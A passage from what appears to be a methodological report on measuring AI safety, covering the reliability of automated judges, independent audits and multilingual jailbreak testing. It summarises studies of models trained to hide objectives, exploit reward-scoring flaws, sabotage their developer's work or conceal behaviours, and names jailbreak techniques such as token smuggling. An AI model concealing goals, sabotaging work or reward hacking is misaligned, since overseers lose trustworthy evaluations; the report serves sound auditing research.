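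Accuracy also depended on which model had written the responses. When the researchers sent the requests directly, without a jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier was right on as few as 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 58% for a larger Gemma model. For Llama's responses, another judge, JailJudge, gave a harmful response a higher score than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the jailbreak; chance is 50%. Changing the score at which JailJudge flags a response would not fix this, because its scores barely separate harmful responses from harmless ones.

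Much of the contrast with Gao's results comes from how Schwinn and colleagues chose the responses. People labeled only responses that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, which excluded most plain refusals. They labeled 1,437 of the 6,642 responses (22%) harmful, so most of the sample were StrongREJECT's false alarms. The labeling rule also counted a response as harmful if the model tried to help but gave instructions that would not work, and a judge with a different rule would disagree on such responses.

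A judge can be highly accurate overall and still be close to guessing on the responses that matter most. Suppose an audit collects 900 plain refusals and 100 responses that are hard to label. The failure rate depends almost entirely on the 100 hard responses. A judge that labels every refusal correctly but only 55% of the hard responses correctly is 95.5% accurate overall.

If an auditor counts a prompt as failed after a single flag, repeated sampling increases the number of prompts wrongly counted as failures. Suppose a model never gives an unsafe response, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. With one run per prompt, 1% of prompts appear to fail. This rises to 18% with 20 runs and 63% with 100. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, a jailbreak that can sample up to 10,000 responses per request appeared the most successful. After they corrected for false alarms, it was the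 least successful. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

### Agreement beyond chance

Developers often validate a judge by reporting its agreement rate with human labels. Norman and colleagues compared this rate with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, for 21 judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, judges matched the experts' choices between two answers 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. For each judge, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than the agreement rate.

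Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48 to chance agreement, but chance explains only part of it. With three possible labels (a win for either answer, or a tie), they put chance agreement at about one-third. At that level, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, and a kappa of 0.48 would correspond to agreement of about 65%. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the agreement rate leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If so, judges are good at picking the better answer but much worse at recognizing ties. An auditor reading a published agreement rate therefore needs to know which items it leaves out.

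A judge that does well on one benchmark may do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but ranked 20th of 21 on JudgeBench. Kappa also varied much more between judges on JudgeBench, from 0.27 to 0.88. These benchmarks test preferences and correctness, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a judge can recognize dangerous advice.

### Correcting a failure rate for judge error

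An auditor who knows a judge's error rates can correct the failure rate it reports. Solving the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues for the true rate, with TPR for the judge's recall and FPR for its false positive rate, gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a judge catches 65% of unsafe responses (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of safe ones (its specificity), so its false positive rate (FPR) is 5%. If it flags 8% of responses, the corrected rate of unsafe responses is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.65 − 0.05), or 5%. In 1,000 responses, 50 would be unsafe. The judge would catch about 32 of those and wrongly flag about 48 of the 950 safe responses, for a total of 80 flagged.

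When failures are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. It falls from 5% to 1.7% if the true specificity is 93% instead of 95%, and rises to 8.1% if it is 97%. An error in sensitivity matters less, since lowering sensitivity from 65% to 55% raises the corrected rate only from 5% to 6%. To estimate a specificity of about 95% to within 2 percentage points, an auditor needs human labels on roughly 460 safe responses. The correction also widens the margin of error, because it divides the random error in the observed rate by 0.6.

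Gao recommends the simpler correction of multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This works for the HarmBench classifier, lowering its reported 53% to 44%, close to the 45% people found. But as Gao acknowledges, it corrects only for false alarms, not for failures the judge missed. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers the rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, even further from the human figure.

Precision also changes with the share of responses that are harmful. In Gao's data, the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless responses. If only 5% of the responses in another audit were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 24% instead of 83.5%. An auditor should therefore measure precision on the responses under audit rather than take it from a published validation study.

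Sensitivity and specificity don't depend directly on how common failures are, but they can change with the type of response. The results from Schwinn and colleagues suggest that an auditor comparing two models needs human labels on responses from both.

### Responses with more than one reasonable label

The correction assumes that every response has one right label. Sometimes a rater considers both "safe" and "unsafe" reasonable, because the rubric is vague or the conversation lacks context. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when raters must choose only one.

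Suppose a person considers both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable labels for each of 100 ambiguous replies, but chooses "not toxic" when forced to pick one. Judge A also rates both labels as reasonable but picks "toxic" when forced. Judge B rates only "not toxic" as reasonable. A standard validation would show that judge B agrees with the person every time and judge A never does, although judge A and the person accept the same labels. If the auditor wants to find every reply that could reasonably be called toxic, judge B would miss all 100.

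Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone, however many are collected, can't reveal how many raters considered both labels reasonable, unless the instructions tell raters what to do in such cases.

An early version of "Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy" tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked seventh when the comparison with human raters used forced choices, but first when it used all the labels that raters would consider reasonable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked first on forced choices, was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small. The final version covers nine models. In it, standard validation chose judges that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the paper's method.

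Guerdan and colleagues asked the judges for every reasonable label but had only forced choices from the human raters, so their results rely on missing human answers that they simulated under a range of assumptions. The experiments show that standard validation can choose the wrong judge, but not how often it does so in practice.

The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. Where that isn't possible, an auditor can ask raters to select every label that could apply. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating on just 100 items worked almost as well as complete data. The auditor, rather than each rater and judge, then has to decide whether a "maybe" counts as a failure.

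### Why more prompts can't replace a second judge

Even with a clear rubric, one judge may favor a particular model's style. Anand uses generalizability theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to work out whether a longer list of prompts can make up for this bias. The method divides the spread in scores into variance components, one for each source, and predicts how reliable the scores would be with a different number of tasks or examiners.

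Anand applied it to benchmarks that rank AI systems by judges' scores. Here a system is a language model with a particular prompt configuration. When the same judges score every system on the same prompts, four components matter besides the real differences between systems:

- System-by-prompt variance arises because some systems do better on particular prompts.
- System-by-judge variance arises because some judges favor particular systems.
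- System-by-prompt-by-judge variance comes from a judge's reaction to one system's response to one prompt.
- Repeat variance arises because a judge may score the same response differently on another run.

With n prompts, J judges and R scores from each judge for each response, the error variance of a system's average score is

(system-by-prompt) / n + (system-by-judge) / J + (system-by-prompt-by-judge) / (nJ) + (repeat) / (nJR)

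Reliability is the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences between systems:

reliability = system variance / (system variance + error variance)

With one judge, J is 1. As the number of prompts grows, every error term shrinks towards zero except the system-by-judge term, which is not divided by n. Reliability therefore can't rise above

single-judge ceiling = system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

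For example, if a judge scores one system an average of 0.3 points higher than other judges would because of the system's style, adding more prompts will not remove that difference.

Anand estimated the ceilings from about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems built on 14 models. Judges scored responses from 0 to 5 on prompts from three public benchmarks and on a set that Anand chose because the systems' scores on them varied widely. Six of the nine judges were current models from two companies. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a second copy of one of the six, accessed through a different provider. Anand treated the six current judges as the main panel and used all nine to test how much the choice of judges matters. The table also shows how many judges are needed for a reliability of 0.8, a common minimum standard, with 30 prompts and three scores per response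 from each judge.

| Prompts | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed, six-judge panel | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed, nine-judge panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 5 | 0.600 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 3 | 0.706 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 1 | 0.792 | 2 |
| Anand's selected prompts | 0.929 | 1 | 0.746 | 2 |

When only current judges are considered, one judge can reach 0.8 on three of the four sets. The estimated ceiling for MT-Bench is just below 0.8, but its 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so one judge might be able to reach 0.8 there too. When all nine judges are considered, every estimated ceiling is below 0.8. The algebra implies that a ceiling exists, but its height depends on which judges an auditor would consider using.

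The figure of 25 judges for MT-Bench understates how much an auditor who already has several judges can gain from more prompts. With only 30 prompts, the system-by-prompt term also limits reliability, however many judges the auditor adds. Anand's variance components imply a limit of about 0.82, so reaching 0.8 takes a very large panel. With all 80 MT-Bench questions, about five judges would be enough.

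Anand also calculated the best way to divide a fixed number of judge calls. On MT-Bench, the best split was 30 prompts with four judges for 120 calls, and 108 prompts with ten judges for 1,080 calls. At every budget tested, the best split had each judge score each response only once. A repeat call to the same judge reduces only the repeat variance, while a call to a different judge also reduces the effect of individual judges' preferences.

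### What changes the ceiling

Anand's data come from benchmarks of answer quality, so the ceilings in the table don't apply directly to safety audits. Judges might agree more about plain refusals than about essay quality, or less about mental health advice. To calculate a safety audit's ceiling, several judges would have to score several models on the same safety prompts.

The ceiling also depends on how much the systems differ. Anand's 42 systems ranged from 2024 models to the strongest current ones. Among ten current frontier models, real differences between systems accounted for only 2.8% of the variance in MT-Bench scores. It is therefore harder than the table suggests to compare similar models, which are often the ones buyers and regulators care about comparing.

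A better rubric can raise the ceiling without more judges. Anand compared a general 0-to-5 rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a 1-to-10 scale and give the judge reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the same systems and prompts, with eight judges, MT-Bench's instructions raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. They also reduced the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 prompts from 18 to three. As with the clinicians' detailed rubric in the previous section, specific instructions leave judges less room to apply their own standards.

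Asking judges to choose between two responses nearly removes the ceiling. When four judges compared each system's response with one from a fixed baseline model, the estimated ceiling was 0.986. The test included only 11 systems, and the 95% interval was 0.934 to 1. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, and for one system the difference was 25 points. An auditor should therefore show each pair in both orders and average the results.

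Pairwise comparison is suited to testing whether one model is safer than another, but it can't show how often either model fails, because the better of two responses may still be dangerous. A failure rate measured by a single judge also depends on how strict that judge is overall, as it does with a single human rater. Anand's formula omits this error because it applies only to comparisons between systems.

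### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding judges helps most when they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If all three are wrong on the same responses, the majority vote is right only 80% of the time.

Models from one family (related models from the same developer) are likely to share mistakes because they often have similar training data and methods. In a separate test with five open models, Anand found that judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them, after adjusting for differences in how they used the scale. Two copies of the same model, run through different providers, disagreed only 1.4% to 5% as much as different current models did.

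The effect on a panel can be large. If the errors of k judges have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them reduces the error variance only as much as averaging

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and even an unlimited number are worth only two. A panel from one family can also look more reliable than it is, because a preference that all its members share never appears as disagreement. Mixing families makes such preferences visible, although Anand found that it did not reduce the number of judges needed.

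Judges from different developers can share mistakes too. Schwinn and colleagues measured each of four judges' accuracy on the responses that the other three had all labeled wrongly. One judge was 54% accurate overall but only 17% accurate on those responses. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, its accuracy would have stayed near 54%. At least two of the four were built on Meta's Llama models, which may explain part of the overlap. Errors in the human labels may also have contributed, since every accurate judge appears to fail on a response that humans mislabeled. Even so, the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a type of request while contradicting the human labels.

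Anand also found that more agreement among judges does not necessarily bring them much closer to experts. On a set of article summaries, increasing the number of judges from one to nine and the number of articles from 10 to 50 raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. The judges' rank correlation with three human experts' scores rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and stopped improving before the panel reached its full size.

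Human labels can correct a shared bias that adding similar judges would only repeat. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the AICET group at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The judges recognized more than 96% of correct feedback but caught less than 25% of incorrect feedback, so most of them leaned towards approval. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, AICET reports that a statistical correction based on a small set of human labels had a smaller maximum error than any method of combining the judges' votes. The task was programming, but a safety auditor whose judges all miss the same kind of harmful response has the same problem.

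## Independent auditors who test the same model

A second auditor starts with only the model and the question, then writes new prompts, sets up a separate harness, chooses the settings and decides when to stop, whereas a second rater or judge checks labels on existing responses. Two auditors who would label every response identically can still reach different conclusions because they collect different responses.

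Suppose a model sometimes helps users write blackmail letters. To discover this, an auditor has to think of testing blackmail, get an unsafe response and recognize it as unsafe. If the chances of these three steps are 50%, 20% and 90%, the auditor has a 9% chance of finding the problem (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9). Running the prompt ten times raises the chance of getting an unsafe response to 89% and the total to 40%. Even with unlimited runs and perfect recognition of unsafe responses, the total can't exceed 50%, because half of all auditors never think of testing blackmail. Raising it further requires another auditor with different ideas about what to test.

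### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore separately tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the body behind the *Best Practice* guidance was then called, organised the pilot to compare methods, so the institutes used public capability benchmarks instead of safety tests. Their technical staff met every week and recorded their settings.

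On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three institutes used the same model and the same style of prompt, with eight worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The US and Singapore institutes even used the same eight examples. Their scores still differed by more than 5 percentage points. After sharing code and reading transcripts together, they traced the gap to limits on response length and to how the software extracted the final answer. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US score of 96.4% and the UK score of 94.8%. An auditor working alone with Singapore's first setup would have had little reason to doubt the 89.9% score. In a safety audit, a length limit could cut off a response after the opening warnings and before the dangerous instructions, making an unsafe response look safe.

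On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes varied their prompts on purpose. The F1 score combines precision and recall.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3% ± 0.4 |
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed, tuned to the test | 82.7% ± 0.3 |

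The gap between the US and UK scores is more than 20 times either institute's stated margin of error. Those margins cover only random error within one setup. Because the institutes meant to differ here, the gap shows how much prompts can matter, but not how much independent auditors' results usually differ. The GSM8K gap was accidental, so it is better evidence of the usual difference, but it is only one case. The institutes later discussed registering methods before a test and agreeing on how to report negative results.

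### Searching for a hidden objective

Open-ended audits leave even more to the auditor, who doesn't know in advance what is wrong with the model or whether anything is. To measure how often such audits succeed, researchers can plant a problem in a model and see whether auditors find it. In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game like this with a model it had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

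Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, since the 95% Wilson interval for three successes out of four is 30% to 95%. People also can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time.

Researchers can rerun an AI agent from the same starting point as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that investigated the same model by chatting with it, searching its training data and examining its internal computation. A single investigation found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Investigations often failed because the agent fixed on an early hypothesis and stopped looking elsewhere. When an outer agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic both developed and tested the agent on this model, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one. The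 agent's success also depended on searching the training data and examining the model's internal computation, so an auditor who could only chat with the model would probably find less.

### How discovery grows with the number of auditors

If each of m auditors independently finds a problem with probability d, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − d)^m

The formula has the same form as the one for repeated runs, but each trial is now an entire audit.

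| Chance that one auditor finds the problem | 2 auditors | 5 auditors | 10 auditors | Auditors needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% | 29 |
| 30% | 51% | 83% | 97% | 9 |
| 60% | 84% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 4 |

If one auditor has a 30% chance of finding a serious problem, that auditor will miss it 70% of the time, so a clean report from them is weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist.

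With Anthropic's 13% success rate per investigation, the formula gives a 43% chance that at least one of four investigations succeeds, and 75% for ten. The combined agent's 42% success rate is no better than the figure for four separate investigations. Combining results can lose a correct finding, because somebody still has to pick it out from the wrong ones.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic that mixed two harmless models with three trained to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Its scores for individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The harmless models also behaved erratically at times, which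 hid the difference in the averages. A researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. That researcher does the same job in Anthropic's real audits and was the only person who tried, so the test doesn't show how often someone else would succeed.

The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of audits, as it does with repeated runs. If each audit has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, ten audits have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured both false alarms and missed detections. Its auditing agent looked for models that a customer had secretly made harmful through extra training, and gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent audited each of eight harmful and five benign models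 20 times. In the combined version, a second agent reviewed ten audits and could investigate further before giving its own score.

| False alarms allowed | Harmful models detected, one audit | Harmful models detected, ten audits combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6% | 49.4% |
| 1% | 20.3% | 50.7% |
| 5% | 40.4% | 55.8% |

The gain is largest in the first row, probably because a threshold that allows no false alarms must exceed the highest score any benign model received. With single audits, one stray high score can raise that threshold. The second agent can discount such a score when it reviews ten audits together.

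### Why a different method can beat many repeats

The formula uses a single d, but some problems are much easier to find than others. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained each one not to admit to its behavior. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and an automated judge counted a success if any guess was right. This makes the success rates higher than they would be for an auditor who had to commit to one answer.

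With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time on average. It discovered an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16. Five investigations would have an 89% chance of finding a behavior at the average rate, but only a 28% chance at a rate of one in 16.

On the same model, the agent found the bias in 15 of 16 investigations when it had a tool that wrote many varied prompts and supplied the first words of the model's response. About 43 chat-only investigations would be needed for the same chance of finding the bias as one investigation with this tool. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single chat-only success, but it shows why a second auditor should use a different method.

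No tool was best for everything. When the agent could read reports from Petri, an open-source auditing tool, it discovered a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 without the reports. But it discovered the animal welfare behavior in only 37, compared with 60 without them, because it spent its effort following up Petri's leads. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool raised the success rate by more than about 2 points over plain chat.

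### How scores change with the auditor model

Petri can also produce scores. One language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and simulates the user and the surroundings. The model under test responds, and a judge scores the conversation. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested two models on coding tasks with two auditors, running each combination 20 times. The same three judges scored every conversation from 1 to 10, with higher scores for more of the unwanted behavior. Reward hacking here means using an unintended workaround on an impossible task, and sycophancy means supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user.

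| Behavior | Model under test | Auditor: GPT-5.6 Sol | Auditor: Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.68 | 3.85 |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.5 | 1.70 | 4.78 |
| Sycophancy | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.70 | 7.40 |
| Sycophancy | Grok 4.5 | 3.35 | 2.35 |

Reward hacking scores were more than twice as high when Grok 4.5 was the auditor. On sycophancy, DeepSeek did worse than Grok with both auditors, but the gap was 2.35 points with one and 5.05 with the other.

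The comparison changed again when both auditors had an existing codebase to draw on. In GPT-5.6's audits, Grok 4.5 now scored worse on sycophancy than DeepSeek, 5.00 against 4.10, while in Grok's audits DeepSeek still scored far worse, 6.50 against 2.80. Random error could explain the difference in GPT-5.6's audits, but a buyer who saw only one auditor's results could still misjudge how much the models differ.

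An auditor's instructions can matter as much as the choice of auditor. When GPT-5.6, acting as auditor, received records of Grok 4.5's past behavior on a reward hacking benchmark and the benchmark's abstract, the reward hacking score rose from 1.70 to 6.12. The abstract alone produced most of this increase. The effect disappeared when Slater and colleagues described reward hacking to the auditor in different terms. In the tests of compliance with harmful instructions, safeguards blocked many of GPT-5.6's requests before it could carry out its audits, leaving gaps in the data unrelated to the models under test. Slater and colleagues suggest piloting such audits with several auditor models.

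*When No Benchmark Exists* measured how much of the variation in SimpleAudit's scores comes from the auditor. Open models of several sizes served as auditor, judge and model under test on eight Norwegian scenarios. Partial η², the share of variance a factor explains after setting aside the other factors' contributions, was 0.52 for the model under test, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These shares need not add up to 1. With GPT-5 added as an auditor and judge, the auditor's value rose to 0.39 and the judge's fell to 0.18.

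According to the paper, changing the auditor alters the gaps between models, while changing the judge mostly moves all models' scores up or down together, which matters little for a comparison. The paper doesn't measure how much of the judge's effect cancels out in this way. A weak auditor may not press hard enough to expose any difference. As auditor, GPT-5 pressed so hard that even the models with intact safeguards scored poorly and the differences between models vanished. An auditor that is ideal for showing that a model can fail may therefore be a poor choice for ranking two models.

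### Estimating the problems that both auditors missed

When two auditors work separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one auditor finds 12 problems and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second auditor found half of the first auditor's 12. If the second auditor also found half of all the problems that exist, then 10 is half of the total:

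estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the auditors found 16 different problems (12 + 10 − 6), so an estimated 4 remain unseen. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. An overlap of 4 would have given an estimated total of 30, and an overlap of 8 would have given 15.

The calculation assumes that the second auditor is as likely to find a problem the first auditor missed as one the first auditor found. Auditors who share methods break this assumption, because they find the same easy problems and miss the same hard ones. Suppose a model has 40 problems, 10 obvious and 30 obscure, and each auditor finds 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones. On average, each finds 11, with about 6.7 in common. The estimated total is then 18, which implies that about 3 problems remain unseen, when the real number is about 25. Two auditors who use the same agent or start from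 the same published prompts could easily underestimate the total in this way. If both test only in English, the estimate leaves out problems that appear only in other languages.

Some mistakes make the estimate too high instead. If the auditors divide the topics between them, their lists hardly overlap and the estimated total becomes far too large. False findings also inflate it. If two of the second auditor's 10 problems are labelling errors that the first auditor didn't make, the correct estimate is 12 × 8 / 6, or 16. The auditors should therefore confirm each finding before they compare lists, and agree on when two findings count as the same problem.

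### The evaluator effect in usability testing

Software usability researchers have studied disagreement between evaluators since the 1990s. They often measure agreement as the number of problems two evaluators both found, divided by the number that at least one of them found. In the capture-recapture example, this is 6 out of 16, or 38%.

In *The evaluator effect* (2003), Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen reviewed 11 studies in which several people evaluated the same system by the same method. Average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Both novice and experienced evaluators disagreed, and they disagreed about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. Hertzum and Jacobsen attributed the disagreement to vague goals, procedures and criteria for what counts as a problem. The simplest remedy they proposed was to use several evaluators.

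A larger review, Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, separates the effect of a second auditor from that of a second rater. It collected 33 results, with a median agreement between evaluators of 27%. The median was 59% in studies where the evaluators all watched the same people use the software, as raters label the same responses. It was 17% for the other 23 results, in which evaluators mostly gathered their own evidence. In one of those studies, four teams listed 162 problems in a calendar program, and only one problem appeared on all four lists.

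Evaluators also disagreed in part when they watched the same evidence. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators analyze the same four recorded sessions. Of the 93 problems they found, 20% were on all four evaluators' lists and 46% were on just one. Of the severe problems, 41% were on all four lists and 22% were on just one.

Agreement also gives a rough value for d. If two evaluators independently find any given problem with probability d, their expected agreement is about d / (2 − d). An agreement of 17% then corresponds to a d of 29%, and five such evaluators would together find about 82% of the problems. As with capture-recapture, this estimate is too optimistic if some problems are harder to find than others.

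The causes of the evaluator effect apply to safety audits better than the percentages do. Safety auditors also choose their own tasks and often work with loose definitions of a problem. But they can rerun the prompt that produced a dangerous response and save the response for others to read, whereas usability evaluators rely largely on interpretation to decide whether a menu is confusing. Safety auditors may therefore agree more easily on a problem once one of them has found it.

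Safety auditors can't count on the worst problems being the easiest to find. More evaluators noticed the severe usability problems, possibly because a severe problem tends to stop users from continuing. A model's most dangerous failure may appear only after an unusual prompt, or in one run out of a thousand. Sheshadri and colleagues also showed that training can make a model better at hiding its behavior.

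## Tests of the same prompts in several languages

Auditors who use different methods find different problems, but if they all write in English, they will all miss any failure that occurs only in another language. Several research groups and government institutes have therefore sent models the same prompts in many languages. Their results show that changing the language can make a model fail more or less often, but the effect of the language is hard to separate from the effects of translation, raters and chance.

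### Why more English runs can't replace another language

A translated prompt is a new prompt with its own failure probability. Running an English request a thousand times gives a precise estimate of how often the English version fails, but does not measure how often the Telugu version does.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small test in which Llama 3.1 8B received the same 75 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. It gave no unsafe responses in English and 35 among the 375 responses in the other five languages, or 9.3%. By the rule of three, an auditor working only in English would have put the upper limit on the failure rate at 4%. Ten runs of each English prompt, all with safe responses, would have lowered the limit for those prompts to 0.4%, even further from the rate in the other languages.

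The evidence for any one of those languages is weaker. Tagalog had five unsafe responses in 75, and a standard test comparing five with none gives a p-value of about 0.06. The pooled result is much harder to attribute to chance, although it includes the same 75 requests five times.

For a claim about users of many languages, language adds one more term to the error variance:

(variance between languages) / (number of languages tested)

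If the auditor tests only one language, adding prompts and runs doesn't change this term, just as it doesn't change a single judge's preferences. The formula also assumes that the auditor draws languages at random. In practice, auditors test the languages their colleagues speak, so a good result in ten languages doesn't extend to an eleventh.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets, or 78.5%, were only in English. The share of audits done only in English could be higher or lower. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) describes another 2025 survey, in which Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications on language model safety. They found that the gap between English and other languages was growing, and that even widely used non-English languages got little attention.

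*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined the Hausa, Swahili and French parts of 20 datasets and found that claims about a dataset's overall coverage often did not hold for the individual languages.

### The joint exercise in ten languages

Before February 2025, government institutes from eight countries and the European Union tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the work. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) describes the method and results but calls the models A and B without identifying which is which.

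The full English set had 699 prompts: 251 on jailbreaking, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The test then had four steps:

1. The institutes translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. They used both human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results.
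2. Singapore sent the prompts to both models.
3. A third model, acting as the judge, marked each response as acceptable or unacceptable and as a refusal or not.
4. Speakers of each language reviewed the responses, and their label replaced the judge's wherever the two differed.

On average across languages, 85.1% of model A's responses and 73.7% of model B's were acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. The rate was above 80% in every language for model A and above 60% for model B, and stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English rate. Most other languages had slightly lower rates than English, including Mandarin and Japanese, for which developers have plenty of training text.

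Both models were weakest on jailbreaking. Many of these prompts gave the model a secret or a rule and then tried to make it break the rule. The attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. In French, both models scored above 90% against token smuggling, which disguises forbidden words, but only 20% against attacks that manipulate the output format.

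These attack rates may not apply to real products. Developers normally put their instructions in a separate system prompt, but the exercise combined the instructions and the attack in one message, making it harder for a model to distinguish which to follow.

Privacy was the exception to the general pattern. English scored about 8 points below the best other language with model A and about 14 points below with model B.

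### How large a gap one run can show

The published results come from a single run in each language. Suppose 85% of responses are acceptable in both of two languages. With n prompts in each, the standard error of the gap between their scores is

√(2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / n)

An observed gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 times this figure.

| Prompts compared | n | Smallest significant gap |
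|---|---|---|
| Full set | 699 | 3.7 points |
| Jailbreaking | 251 | 6.2 points |
| Privacy | 148 | 8.1 points |
| Any one of the other categories | 100 | 9.9 points |
| AnswerCarefully, a Japanese dataset that supplied some of the privacy prompts | 48 | 14.3 points |

One run of the full set is therefore enough to show a gap of 10 to 15 points. It isn't enough to rank French below English, because their average scores differed by only about 1 point. Model A's 8-point privacy gap is borderline, and it's exaggerated because it is the difference between English and whichever other language happened to score highest. Model B's 14-point gap is harder to explain by chance.

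Some of the more detailed findings depend on very few responses. Both models did 6 to 8 points better in French than in English on one group of privacy questions, but that group had 36 prompts, so the difference is two or three responses. On AnswerCarefully, the judge scored one model at 91.7% in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one response in 48.

Comparing the two versions of each prompt directly gives a more sensitive test. South Korea's institute found 127 cases in which the Korean and English responses to a jailbreaking prompt really differed and the attack succeeded in only one language. That language was Korean in 98 cases and English in 29. Random mismatches would split about evenly, and this split is about six standard deviations from even. If the count covers both models, there were 502 pairs, and the attacks succeeded 13.7 percentage points more often in Korean.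 So one run can establish an overall difference, although it can't show which of the 127 mismatches would happen again.

### What else changes when the language changes

The standard error covers only random error. Each language also had its own annotators and translations, and any effect they had on the scores looks like an effect of language.

Farsi and Telugu each had one annotator for all responses. Korean had four reviewers, who often disagreed and sometimes changed their own labels on a second reading. If annotators' acceptance rates typically differ from the average by 5 points, a comparison between two languages with one annotator each has an extra standard error of about 7 points. The smallest statistically significant gap on the full set would then rise from 3.7 to about 14 points, close to the largest gaps in the exercise, and adding prompts would not lower it much.

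The annotators applied different standards in some cases. Two responses about disabling copyright protection, one in French and one in English, had similar content, but only the French annotator considered the details specific enough to be unacceptable. When a model repeated a secret password by accident, the Mandarin annotator counted the attack as successful, but the English annotator did not.

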